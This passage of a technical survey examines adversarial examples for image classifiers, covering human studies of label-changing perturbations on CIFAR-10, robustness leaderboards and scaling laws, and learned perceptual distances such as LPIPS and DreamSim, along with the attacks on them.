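The attack lowers the loss on the original label, which keeps the classifier confident. Whenever a step would bring the image closer to the original than $\varepsilon$, the attack pushes it back out to that distance. On CIFAR-10, the objects turn into coloured noise, while a ResNet-18 still gives the original label a probability of almost 1.

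Borji tested five people on these images. They recognised 85% of the unaltered pictures, 63% of those altered by an L2 distance of 5, 37% at a distance of 8 and 8% at a distance of 16. The last figure comes from only 12 answers, of which ten were "cannot tell", one was correct and one named a different class.

This result distinguishes Borji's images from the invariance-based examples of Tramèr and colleagues. In those examples, people agree on a new label, as when a 3 becomes a 5, and the classifier's answer is wrong. But when people cannot tell what a picture shows, the oracle assigns it to the garbage class, which the formal definition excludes. The picture no longer has a true label, so none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes would be correct.

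The original label may not be a mistake. VGG-11, which was not used to create the images, still recognised 49% of them at a distance of 16, compared with 15% of pictures with the same amount of random noise. The images evidently retain some information about the original object that networks can use but people cannot. The classifier's near-total confidence is harder to defend, because it gives the user no hint that the picture has become unrecognisable to people.

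An adversarially trained network with a robust accuracy of 45% under PGD was as easy to attack this way as an undefended one, with a success rate of 100%. This is expected, because adversarial training only constrains the network's output close to the training images, and these perturbations move far from them.

A system could instead try to detect such pictures and refuse to label them. Detectors based on low confidence found none of the altered CIFAR-10 images. A detector that measures how far the network's internal features are from those of normal training images found all of them. But when Borji added this distance to the attack's objective, the detection rate fell to zero. The attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time, with perturbations as large as before.

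## Where pixel distances misjudge natural photographs

The digit experiments used L-infinity budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, which are large enough to erase much of a digit. Budgets for photographs are much smaller. The standard one for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Researchers who measure robust accuracy at this budget assume that no perturbation within it changes the true label, but this assumption appears to fail for several percent of test pictures.

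The adversary can change all 3,072 values of a picture by 8/255 each, or about 3% of the range. Darkening one area by this amount and brightening the area next to it by the same amount changes the contrast between them by 16/255, or about 6% of the range. This is enough to erase a faint edge or draw a new one on a plain background. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a few faint edges may be all that distinguishes a deer from a horse.

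### Testing people on attacked pictures

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can still recognise pictures that fool a very robust network. They ran AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 against their best network on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. The network mislabelled 2,629 of the attacked pictures, so its robust accuracy was 73.71%.

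Three members of the research team then labelled those 2,629 pictures at their own pace. For each, they chose one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. They also labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images, labelled the attacked pictures as a fourth rater.

The three people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures on average, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get the other 7,371 pictures right, which gives an average human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole attacked test set.

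This estimate is rough because it relies on three raters from the team running the study. The attack searched for pictures that fool the network, so the estimate also doesn't measure how people would do against an attack designed to fool them. Such an attack could only lower the figure.

Around a third of the estimated human error would remain without any attack, probably because the network tends to fail on pictures that are hard to begin with. People did about 25 percentage points worse on the attacked pictures than on the unaltered versions, so they must have mislabelled roughly 11% of the unaltered ones too, or about 300 pictures (3% of the test set).

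Bartoldson and colleagues also tried to identify the pictures that no longer show their original class. They counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 (7.3% of the test set) were invalid.

For 39% of the invalid pictures, or about 280, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label. Bartoldson and colleagues call these pictures deceptive. A deceptive picture has in effect gained a new true label, but robust accuracy still counts the network's answer as an error. The remaining invalid pictures are ambiguous. They show no clear object, so they belong in the oracle's garbage class.

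### What a robust accuracy of 75% means

A network with 75% robust accuracy fails on 25% of the test pictures. If the same 727 pictures are invalid for this network and it fails on all of them, they account for about 7 of the 25 percentage points. The other 18 are real errors on pictures that people can still label.

Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 7,500 out of 9,273, or 81%. It also raises the estimated human accuracy from 90% to 96%, so the network still trails people by about 15 points, almost the same gap as before.

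For about 2.8% of the test pictures, the perturbation budget includes a deceptive picture in which most raters saw something other than the original label. Any network with a true robust accuracy above roughly 97% must therefore keep the original label on some of these deceptive pictures. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this failure on digits at much larger budgets.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing from the benchmark the test pictures that AutoAttack can make invalid. This would make the scores easier to interpret, but it would discard a picture because of one attack on one network. A different perturbation of the same picture might fool another network without changing what people see in it. A fair correction would need new human labels for every network tested.

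Invalid pictures may also affect training. In one example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the weaker PGD attack used during training turned a picture of a horse into one that people could read as either a horse or a dog. Adversarial training then trains the network to label that picture "horse". They describe this evidence as preliminary and did not measure how often such ambiguous pictures occur.

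### Current scores and how researchers reached them

The network from the human study still led the CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers, in April 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a June 2026 preprint, also lists it first. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at this budget, all published between 2018 and 2024. There may be newer networks that nobody has submitted, but the ranking shows no recent progress.

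The best scores on the leaderboard rose quickly at first, from 44% for the network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 to 66% in 2020. They then reached 71% in 2023 and 73.7% in 2024. The best score on CIFAR-100 is about 42.7%.

Much of the recent gain comes from training on pictures made by image generators. The 2023 CIFAR-10 record used 50 million of them, and Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million to train a network with 366 million parameters. Each training step includes ten steps of PGD, so it takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary step.

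They also found that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large for the amount of data. One earlier network had set a record of 70.7%. With the same computation, a network with less than a third as many parameters reached 71.6% because it trained on more pictures.

One entry, *MeanSparse* (2024), appears to do better, scoring 75.28% under AutoAttack. It takes the trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues and, before each activation function, replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself. This blocks small variations that an adversary might exploit.

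However, RobustBench ranks it second, because a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. Small changes within the blocked range do not affect the operation's output, so the gradient there is zero and gives an attack no direction to follow. The stronger attack substitutes a smoother function when it computes the gradient, as the attack on image quilting did. The added operation therefore seems to have made the network harder to attack with standard tools without making it more robust.

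### The limit predicted by scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss. For a network with $N$ parameters, trained on $D$ synthetic pictures that are statistically indistinguishable from real ones, it is

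$$L(N, D) = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48.$$

The first two terms shrink slowly as the network and dataset grow. Multiplying both $N$ and $D$ by ten takes about a hundred times as much computation and removes only about 40% of the loss from these terms. The last term, 0.48, remains at any network or dataset size.

A second fit converts the loss into accuracy under a PGD attack:

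$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

Setting $L = 0.48$ gives 89.8%, close to the estimated human accuracy of 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available at the time.

They take the close match as evidence that invalid pictures explain the remaining loss. The explanation is plausible, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. They fitted an alternative formula to the same kind of data, and its final term of 0.52 converts to about 87% by the same method. The first formula levels off at about 84% for the best synthetic pictures they had. The most robust network they trained reached 74%, well below all these limits.

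The two figures also measure different things. The scaling law predicts how a network would do against attacks aimed at it, while the human figure comes from people viewing pictures made to fool a different system. Part of the constant term may also come from the network design or the training method, since all the networks in the fit were of one type. The scaling law is good evidence that adding data and computation to the current method won't bring robust accuracy close to 100%, but it cannot show how much of the remaining error is due to changed labels.

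### Whether one network's pictures represent the budget

A budget of 8/255 allows an enormous number of perturbations of each picture, and an attack finds only a few. The network under attack determines which ones it finds. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who found that perturbations made against robust networks fool people more easily than those made against ordinary networks. In an earlier study by Elsayed and colleagues, perturbations made against ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look.

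The 7.3% of invalid pictures can therefore be read as a rough lower bound on the share of test pictures that have at least one label-changing or unrecognisable version within the budget. The true share could be higher because nobody searched directly for perturbations that change what people see. The figure doesn't describe a typical perturbation at this budget, and attacking an undefended network would probably produce far fewer invalid pictures. It also depends on the judgement of four raters.

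Fort reported something similar in January 2025 for a different kind of defence. While attacking a strong version of the multi-resolution self-ensemble within the 8/255 budget, he found pictures of a house that the model labelled "road" and of the sea that it labelled "mountain". He showed both to a lecture audience with a short list of classes, and most people chose the same wrong labels as the model.

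These are only two pictures, presumably chosen because the effect was striking, and the short list may have influenced the audience. Fort says that such cases were "not infrequent" among successful attacks but gives no count. Still, his observation shows that label changes at this budget are not limited to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

Robust networks also label some pictures differently from one another. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers give different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. For each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures, the labels matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time.

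The average had to be 50% because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so each human choice agreed with exactly one of them. The result shows only that none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the others. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

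The generated pictures show that robust classifiers have different boundaries between classes, so attacks on several of them would probably find different invalid pictures. A good estimate of label changes within the standard budget would have to combine the results of these attacks. The generated pictures can't provide that estimate because they are not small perturbations of photographs.

### Earlier warnings at larger budgets

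Researchers had already noticed the problem at larger budgets. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Sharif and colleagues in which L-infinity perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people who labelled CIFAR-10 pictures. They also cite 2019 work by Tsipras and colleagues that used perturbations of 32/255 to gradually turn pictures of one CIFAR-10 class into pictures of another.

Some researchers have tried to train CIFAR-10 networks to withstand every perturbation of up to 32/255. Tramèr and colleagues warn that such defences may already be too invariant.

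The problem also occurs in larger photographs. In a 2018 study by Co and colleagues, a patterned perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. Both "shower curtain" and several kinds of cat are ImageNet classes, so the correct label becomes debatable. Random noise of the same L-infinity size has no such effect. This perturbation is four times the 4/255 limit that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, and no one seems to have counted invalid pictures at 4/255 in the way they have been counted for CIFAR-10.

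### Equal distances with different meanings

The cat example compares two changes of equal L-infinity size. Tramèr and colleagues give a similar comparison for the L2 norm. They replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19. Adding random noise with the same norm to the original photograph left the goldfinch easy to recognise. In another pair, with a norm of 22, they replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry.

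Replacing an object in a photograph and adding noise to the whole photograph can produce changes with the same L2 norm, because the norm adds up squared changes wherever they occur. Suppose an object covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph, about 2% of its area. Replacing the object changes 3,072 color values. If the typical change is 0.35, the L2 norm is $0.35 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 19. Noise spread over all 150,528 values reaches the same norm with a typical change of 0.05.

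As with the handwritten 1 and 7, any L2 budget that allows the noise also allows the pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this will happen in any dataset with small objects, because an adversary can cover or replace a small object without changing much of the picture.

The L-infinity norm is better at detecting a replaced object, since the replacement usually changes at least some pixels by a large amount. But it measures only the largest change to any pixel, not how many pixels change or whether the changes form a pattern, so it gives the shower-curtain print the same distance as random noise with the same largest change.

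Random noise made pictures harder for a second network to recognise than Borji's optimised perturbations of the same size did. A norm measures the amount of change but not its direction, so it can overstate or understate the harm a change does.

The L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all values, has similar problems. An L1 budget of 20 lets an adversary change 20 values from black to white, or 1,275 values by 4/255 each. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested how much an attack depends on large changes to a few values by keeping the L1 budget fixed and capping the change to any single value.

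On ImageNet photographs and an undefended ResNet-50, a standard L1 attack succeeded 89% of the time without a cap and 85% with a cap of 4/255. The cap reduced the median perceptual distance between the original and attacked pictures by about 68%, as measured by LPIPS, which is computed from a neural network's features. A cap of 8/255 on another attack reduced this distance by 38%. Two successful attacks can therefore have the same L1 budget but very different perceptual distances.

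The capped attack used less of its budget, which could explain part of the reduction but probably not all of it. Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack with the L1 size that the capped attack had actually used. The largest change to any value was typically 0.46 without the cap and 0.016 with it, so the perturbations still had very different structures. The researchers did not show the pictures to people, and they claim only that the measured distance is lower, not that the capped perturbations are invisible.

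The result also depends on the network. For an ImageNet transformer trained to withstand L-infinity perturbations, even the loosest cap tested lowered the success of the same attack by more than 5%. This is expected, because the training had already made the network resistant to small changes in every value.

### Pixel norms as a minimum test

Pixel norms still have a use. A classifier that changes its answer because of noise nobody can see is faulty, whatever the right measure of similarity is. Tramèr and colleagues likewise say that classifiers should withstand the random noise in their goldfinch example. A test with a small Lp budget can reveal this fault without any new human labels.

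The human study supports this defence even at 8/255. Of the 2,629 attacked pictures that fooled the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, 1,902 were still valid, so about 72% of its failures were real errors. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 0% at this budget, and changed labels can explain at most a small part of its failures. The rise in robust accuracy from 0% to 74% is therefore real progress in resisting perturbations that leave the content intact.

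A classifier that fails the test is too sensitive, but one that passes may still misclassify a picture shifted by one pixel or ignore changes that people see. Small differences between scores also become harder to interpret as the scores approach 90%, because a higher score may then mean that the network is keeping labels that no longer fit.

Training a classifier for robustness under the norm is riskier than using the norm to test it. In the digit experiments, even training with perturbation budgets below 0.1 made networks more likely to miss a change in an image's true label. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that training for robustness within an Lp ball may never produce a classifier that withstands arbitrary adversarial examples.

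The defence is also strongest at budgets where the noise is invisible, and at 8/255 it may not be. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people judged whether pictures had been altered by 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. The instructions used a picture altered by 8/255 as the example of a "highly perturbed" image. Reporting robust accuracy at 1/255 and 2/255 alongside the standard figure would show how many of a network's failures occur where the label is hardly in doubt.

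## Measuring image similarity with learned perceptual distances

Pixel norms compare two images one value at a time, so they can assign the same distance to replacing an object and adding noise. A learned perceptual distance instead compares the features that a neural network computes from each image. These distances match people's judgements of similarity better than pixel norms do, and classifiers trained against perturbations bounded by such a distance also resist some attacks not used in training. However, an adversary can also fool the network that computes the distance.

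### From network features to a distance

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang et al., 2018) introduced LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which became the standard perceptual distance. It uses a network, such as AlexNet or VGG, already trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

Both images go through the network, and the program keeps the feature maps of several layers, usually five. At each position, a layer produces a list of numbers, one per channel. The program scales each list to length 1, subtracts the two images' lists at the same position, multiplies each channel's difference by a weight, and adds up the squares. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers:

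$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{p} \big\| w_l \odot (\hat{y}^{\,l}_{p} - \hat{y}^{\,l}_{0,p}) \big\|_2^2.$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{p}$ is the scaled list for image $x$ at position $p$ of layer $l$, $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{0,p}$ is the list for $x_0$, $H_l W_l$ is the number of positions, and $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel.

Suppose a layer has two channels, both with weight 1, and at one position gives (3, 4) for one image and (4, 3) for the other. Scaling each to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so this position contributes $0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08$. If the second image gave (6, 8) instead, the contribution would be zero, because the features would be stronger but in the same proportion.

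### Testing the distance against people

To compare distances with human judgement, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgements of small image patches, most of them in a two-alternative test, where a person sees a patch and two distorted versions and chooses the version that looks closer to the original. The distortions include noise, blur, shifts, warps and the output of image-processing networks. A distance's score on this test is the share of human answers that picked the version with the smaller distance from the original.

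The L2 norm matched 63.2% of people's answers, and SSIM, an older formula that compares local image structure, matched 63.1%. AlexNet's features matched 68.9% even without learned weights. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, so the features closed about half of the gap between L2 and people.

A distance could score higher than the human figure, which Zhang and colleagues call a ceiling. If four out of five people prefer one version, a distance that always matches the majority preference scores 80%, but two randomly chosen people would agree only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time.

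Learning the channel weights from human answers slightly raised agreement on the output of real image-processing programs, by 0.3 points for AlexNet and 1.5 for VGG. Retraining the whole network on the answers improved agreement on the artificial distortions but lowered it on these images, so human answers about one set of distortions evidently don't teach a network to judge similarity in general.

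### DreamSim and whole-image similarity

LPIPS compares local patterns, so it can miss similarities in pose or layout. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) built a distance for whole images. They used an image generator to make 100,000 triplets, each with a reference picture and two variations from the same prompt, such as "An image of a [category]". People chose the variation closer to the reference. The resulting dataset, NIGHTS, contains the 20,019 triplets that received at least six votes, all for the same variation.

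DreamSim joins the feature vectors of three large encoders: CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two images' joined vectors. Training adjusts under 1% of each encoder's parameters. If $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the distances from the reference to the two variations and people chose the second, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; 0.05 - (d_0 - d_1)\big).$$

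The loss pushes the two distances apart until the preferred variation is closer by at least 0.05.

DreamSim matched people on 96.2% of the test triplets, while DINO alone matched them on about 90%. These scores aren't comparable with the much lower ones of LPIPS on patches, because Fu and colleagues discarded about 80% of their triplets, including every one on which people disagreed. DreamSim scores only 73.1% on the patches that Zhang and colleagues used.

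Fu and colleagues removed parts of the pictures and found that DreamSim relies more on the foreground than on the background. It also responds to colour and layout, but mirroring the reference picture has little effect on its choices.

### Attacks within an LPIPS budget

A perceptual distance can replace the pixel norm in an attack. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) let the adversary use any image $x'$ whose LPIPS distance from the original image $x$ is at most $\varepsilon$. They set all channel weights to 1 and take the square root of the sum, which gives the Euclidean distance between the feature vectors $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$.

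PGD is hard to apply here because there is no simple formula for returning an image to the allowed set. Their strongest attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), uses a penalty instead:

$$\max_{x'} \; \Big[\max_{i \neq y}\big(z_i(x') - z_y(x')\big) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 - \varepsilon\big)\Big].$$

The first term measures how far the score of the highest-scoring wrong class exceeds that of the correct class $y$, where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$. The second term is zero within the budget and grows outside it. The attack tries different values of $\lambda$, then moves any image still outside the budget back into it. Unlike the smoothness penalty in stAdv, the budget defines a fixed set of allowed images, so robust accuracy is well defined.

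Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS reflects what people notice in attacked images. Participants saw an original and an altered image for one second each and said whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated strongly with the share of people who noticed a difference ($r = 0.94$). This is good evidence that LPIPS can set comparable budgets for different attacks, but weaker evidence about any single image, because averaging hides the variation between images.

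### Training on perceptual attacks

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is adversarial training that replaces PGD with a faster version of LPA. This version doesn't search for the best $\lambda$ or enforce the budget at the end, so some training images may exceed the budget.

The distance can be computed with a separate AlexNet or with the classifier itself. If the classifier is used, what counts as a small perturbation changes as the classifier learns.

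The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures labelled correctly in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments. The warps use Xiao and colleagues' method, and the recolouring attack changes colours consistently across the picture. The "Any of four" column counts a picture as correct only if the classifier withstands all four attacks in the preceding columns. "Worst of four attacks" training uses whichever of the four gives the highest loss.

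| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | Warps | Recolouring | Any of four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Worst of four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT, own features | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
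| PAT, AlexNet features | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

PAT with the classifier's own features does about as well against the four attacks as training on all of them, although it uses none of them in training and takes a quarter of the time. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures is 12 points lower than with standard training. The AlexNet version is more robust, but its accuracy is 23 points lower than with standard training. Both versions protect clearly less well against L-infinity attacks than L-infinity training does, so PAT trades some protection against a known attack for broader protection.

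On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the test also included an attack that works through JPEG compression. PAT with the classifier's own features kept 32.5% accuracy against all five attacks, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L-infinity training. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 72.6%, which is 16.5 points below standard training and 2.7 points below L2 training.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain the broader protection by measuring each attack's perturbations. Attacks that people notice about equally often have similar LPIPS distances but very different L2 and L-infinity norms. A pixel budget would therefore have to be huge to cover the warps, whereas a moderate LPIPS budget covers them all.

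PAT has two limitations. First, LPA still reduces the best networks to 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100, so for most pictures an adversary can find a perturbation of the kind that training was meant to prevent. Second, the unseen attacks did not include the rotations and translations of Engstrom and colleagues. Rotations of up to 30 degrees would probably exceed any budget meant for imperceptible changes.

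### Reversing DreamSim's choices

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tests perceptual distances under direct adversarial attack. The attack slightly changes the reference picture in a triplet so that the variation people rejected has the smaller distance to it. DreamSim's agreement with people on NIGHTS fell from 96.2% to 0.5% with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and to 0.9% with an L2 budget of 3.

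These figures show how often choices were reversed, not how much the score changed. A small change may be enough to reverse a choice, because DreamSim's training stops pushing two distances apart once they differ by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 2.

The weakness affects filters that compare a new picture with a collection of labelled examples. With DreamSim as the distance, such a filter recognised 95.6% of pornographic images, but only 5.4% after an attack with a budget of 8/255. The attacker knew the encoder but not the examples in the collection.

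### How a shift affects the two distances

LPIPS should be sensitive to shifts because it compares features at the same position. Suppose one channel responds to a thin line and another to plain background. A row of four positions with a line in the second gives the lists (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1). Moving the line one position to the right swaps the second and third lists. The squared difference is then 2 at each of these two positions, so the average over the row is 1, half the largest possible value for this layer. In deeper layers, a one-pixel shift is only a fraction of the distance between positions, but it also causes aliasing.

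Averaging the features over the row before comparing them would remove the difference, since both rows contain one line and three pieces of background. But the distance would then no longer depend on layout, so it could be small between a face and a scrambled face.

Ghildyal and Liu published ST-LPIPS, a shift-tolerant version of LPIPS, in 2022. *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) compared it with six other distances on generated pictures. DreamSim matched human judgments best, two points ahead of second-place CLIP. The pictures were different images from the same prompt, not shifted copies, so the test doesn't show whether ST-LPIPS tolerates shifts.

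DreamSim compares one vector per image instead of matching features position by position, which may help with large displacements. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) found that DreamSim was more consistent than LPIPS in rating two crops of the same texture as closer to each other than a crop is to a synthetic imitation.

Small shifts may still change DreamSim's choices, because one of its three encoders is OpenCLIP, whose nearest neighbour often changed in Shifman and Weiss's one-pixel test. Fine-tuning may have reduced this sensitivity. None of these studies reports how much a one-pixel shift changes an LPIPS or DreamSim score.

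### Three ways to make the distance robust

In 2023, Ghazanfari and colleagues published R-LPIPS, which applies adversarial training to LPIPS. They trained the distance to keep matching people's choices when an attack perturbs the patches.

The same group's *LipSim* (2023) limits how fast the features can change. It trains a new network to imitate DreamSim, using only layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs. The whole network $f$ then satisfies

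$$\|f(x + \delta) - f(x)\|_2 \leq \|\delta\|_2.$$

The bound leads to a certificate, which is simplest when the perceptual distance is the Euclidean distance between feature vectors. Perturbing the reference by $\delta$ then changes its distance to each variation by at most $\|\delta\|_2$. If the two distances are 0.9 and 0.5, their gap is 0.4, and no perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.2 can reverse the choice. If the feature vectors have length at most 1, the gap can't exceed 2, so this argument can't cover perturbations with an L2 norm above 1. Croce and colleagues' attack allows a norm of 3.

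Croce and colleagues start from a large encoder that is already robust. They fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, using one of two methods. TeCoA trains the encoder to match perturbed pictures with the text of their correct class. FARE needs no labels, and keeps the features of perturbed pictures close to those the original encoder $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ gives the clean picture:

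$$\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x + \delta)\|_2^2\Big].$$

The table gives the percent agreement with people that Croce and colleagues measured. The two LipSim versions differ in the margin used for fine-tuning, and all CLIP rows use a ConvNeXt encoder. Zhang and colleagues collected the patches.

| Distance | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, L-infinity 4/255 | NIGHTS, L2 3 | Patches, clean | Patches, L-infinity 4/255 |
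|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim, margin 0.2 | 88.5 | 23.1 | 46.6 | 74.0 | 5.8 |
| LipSim, margin 0.5 | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 26.8 |
| CLIP with TeCoA, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.5 | 74.7 | 29.2 |

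The robust CLIP encoders do best under attack by a wide margin. TeCoA also raised agreement on clean triplets from 87.2% to 92.3% without using similarity judgements. The gain is unusual because adversarial training normally lowers performance on clean images, as it did when the same encoders were used as classifiers. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that change under invisible perturbations and leaves those that people also use.

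More attack steps hardly lowered these scores, and a gradient-free attack found no further weakness. This makes the results more credible than those of defences tested only with a short PGD attack. They still lack a proof, and even the best encoder matches human judgments on fewer than a third of the attacked patches. Many patch comparisons are close, so a small change in distance can reverse them.

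The table doesn't isolate the effect of each repair, because the networks also differ. R-LPIPS uses the much older AlexNet, LipSim uses a network built for certificates, and CLIP was trained on about two billion captioned images. LipSim is still the only one of the three that can guarantee that a small perturbation won't change its choice.

The best distance also depends on the use. In the pornography filter, CLIP with FARE recognised 92.2% of unsafe images before the attack and 75.0% after it. CLIP with TeCoA recognised 79.0% before and 70.4% after, although it had done better than FARE on NIGHTS without tuning. FARE preserves more of the original encoder's features, which probably helps on tasks unlike the similarity test.

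### Measuring the direction of a change

The direction-based threat of Muthukumar and colleagues, which they call projected displacement, avoids neural networks altogether. It rates a perturbation by how far it moves the picture towards other classes. In its practical form, the threat of a perturbation $\delta$ to a picture $x$ is

$$d(x, \delta) = \max_{\tilde{x}} \frac{\max\big(\langle \delta, \tilde{x} - x \rangle,\, 0\big)}{\beta\,\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2^2},$$

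where $\tilde{x}$ ranges over reference images from other classes. With $\beta = 1/2$, moving halfway to a reference image gives a threat of at least 1. The choice of one half is a rule of thumb, since the label must change somewhere on the way but nobody knows exactly where.

Suppose images have only two pixels and no limits on brightness. The original is at (0, 0), and the reference images of other classes are at (4, 0) and (3, 4). The perturbation (2, 0) goes halfway to the first reference image. Its threat is $8/(0.5 \times 16) = 1$ from that image and $6/(0.5 \times 25) = 0.48$ from the second, so its overall threat is 1. The perturbation (0, 2) has a threat of $8/12.5 = 0.64$, all from the second image. The perturbation (−2, 0) moves away from both and has a threat of 0. All three perturbations have the same L2 and L-infinity norms.

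If another class also had pictures near (−2, 0) but the reference set contained none of them, the threat of moving there would still be 0. The method therefore needs labelled examples that cover the other classes well. It also needs the true label of the original picture. For ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues use 50 varied training images per class, or 49,950 reference images for each picture. The method needs no human similarity judgements, which makes it practical for specialised images that even experts find hard to compare.

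The measure handles one of the earlier digit examples correctly. If the reference set contains the 7 made by adding a bar to the left of a handwritten 1, adding that bar has a threat of 2, while moving the 1 a column to the right has no threat from this 7. But the measure still compares pixels and can fail badly on shifts. If the reference set contains a plain grey picture of another class, moving the black and white stripes by one column has a threat of 4, because shifting the stripes and turning them grey both darken the white columns and brighten the black ones.

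Muthukumar and colleagues compared the measure with DreamSim on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using 30 kinds of corruption at five strengths. With either measure, a single threshold could allow most of the corruptions while excluding the replacement of a photograph with one from a different class. No L-infinity threshold could do this. The test was fairly easy because replacing an entire photograph is a much larger change than the small edits that turned a 3 into a 5.

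They also tested ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench with an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and an additional limit on the perturbations. The robust accuracy of the best network rose from 25% to 32%, and that of another from 4% to 17%. An increase was inevitable because any extra limit gives the adversary fewer options. The attack searched without the new limit and only moved its result into the allowed set afterwards, so an attack designed for both limits might lower the new accuracies.

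### Similar pictures with different labels

The exact version of the threat requires knowing the true boundaries between classes, so it has the same problem as a perfectly aligned distance, which Tramèr and colleagues proved would already solve classification.

Laidlaw and colleagues need only a distance that measures whether people can see a change. Such a distance doesn't have to place every picture of a cat closer to other cats than to dogs, so the proof doesn't rule it out. It can replace several pixel budgets with one, but it can't be used to determine whether a visible change alters the label.

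High agreement on NIGHTS doesn't show that a distance can decide this either. All three pictures in a triplet come from the same prompt, so people judge, for example, which of two dogs looks more like a third, not whether a dog has become a wolf. People may find a husky more similar to a wolf than to a poodle, even though the husky and the wolf have different labels in a task that separates dogs from wolves.

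People also judge similarity in more than one way. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and the answer depends on whether colour or shape matters. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) presents a distance that takes a written description of the aspect to compare. For a classifier, that aspect is whatever determines the label, so computing the distance for a prompt such as "the same species of bird" requires recognising the species first.
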